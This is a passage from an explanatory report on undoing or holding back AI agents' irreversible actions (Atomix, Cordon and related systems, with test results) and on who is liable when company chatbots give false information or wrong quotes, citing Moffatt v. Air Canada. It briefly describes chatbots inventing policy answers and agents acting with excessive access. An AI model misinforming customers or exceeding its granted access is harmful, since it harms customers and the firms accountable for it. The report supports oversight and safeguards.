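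Someone also has to choose the compensating actions. In SagaLLM (2025), a language model prepares them when it plans the workflow. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model can pick the wrong action or give it the wrong details. STRATUS keeps a list of what has been done so that a separate agent can undo it. *POLAR* (2026) points out that people can audit the undo steps in such systems only after those steps have run. A firm with a dozen tools can avoid both problems by having a person write and test one compensating action for each tool in advance.

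### Holding back what can't be undone

If an action would be hard to undo, the software can hold it back until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by how easily they can be undone. When an agent books a trip, Atomix reserves the hotel immediately because it can cancel the reservation later. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking then fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email.

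The researchers tested each method on 500 emails that should never go out, because a later step failed or the plan changed.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring an earlier state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding emails until the task succeeds | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly listed as reversible | 300 |

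All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Two older methods also let no invalid emails through, but they needed more programming for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the person who classifies the tools.

In a separate test, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Agents using Atomix completed 57% of customer-service tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects, compared with 53% for agents that restored an earlier state and at most 7% for those using other methods. The test had only 30 tasks, so the top two results differ by a single task. Real tools fail much less often, so the benefit in ordinary use would be smaller.

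Atomix wouldn't have stopped the 20% quotes, because it checks whether the steps succeeded, and every step of a wrong quote can succeed. The firm would have to add its own check before the release, such as a comparison with the discount limit. *Cordon* (2026) includes such a check in the process. It holds all outside effects while it validates the whole task, then releases or discards them. This slows the work down. A customer can't reply to an email that is still in the queue, so long negotiations need several separate transactions.

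### Who answers to the customer

Customers can generally hold a company responsible for its agent's mistakes. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt that customers could book at the ordinary fare and claim the airline's bereavement discount later, but the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the tribunal rejected that defense.

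The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But the principle is older than chatbots, and Sookman (2024) notes that courts had already held companies responsible for what their programmed computers did. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented. Lawyers in other countries still start from *Moffatt*, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) do for South Africa in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

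*Moffatt* concerned false information about a policy. A wrong quote also raises the question of whether the customer's acceptance created a contract. In many countries, a company has a better chance of escaping a contract if the customer knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake. That would help with a quote of $80 for a $10,000 product but hardly with one of $8,000, because a 20% discount is ordinary and the firm allowed it until recently.

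A company may try to withdraw the offer anyway. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, June 2026) describes a car dealer that revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a vehicle because the offer was too good. No court ruled on that offer, but the dealer got unwelcome publicity. Honoring all 12 accepted quotes would cost the invented firm $12,000, and it should take legal advice before withdrawing any of them.

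### Who answers inside the firm

Within the firm, the useful question is who had the power to prevent the mistake. This is easier to settle before anything goes wrong.

| Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do, and when it stops | The agent's owner, in sales operations |
| Whether the discount limit is up to date | The rule's owner, the pricing manager |
| Which systems the agent's account can open | The person in IT who grants access |
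| Whether to approve an exception | The approver, if the request contained the necessary facts |
| What the request asks for | The person who triggered the run |

For the five days of wrong quotes, the pricing manager is responsible for the old page, and the agent's owner is responsible for letting it send 50 quotes without a cap. A salesperson who only asked for a quote did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, Amazon's explanation of the Kiro interruption as "user error" is incomplete, because someone else may have set up a role with too much access.

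People are more likely to report mistakes if they don't expect to be blamed for someone else's decision. Princeton University recommends that firms record and analyze agents' failures the way the aviation industry does. For the discount error, the record should include how long the wrong quotes went unnoticed, which limit stopped them, and what has to change, and who has to change it, before the agent handles all ten quotes a day again.
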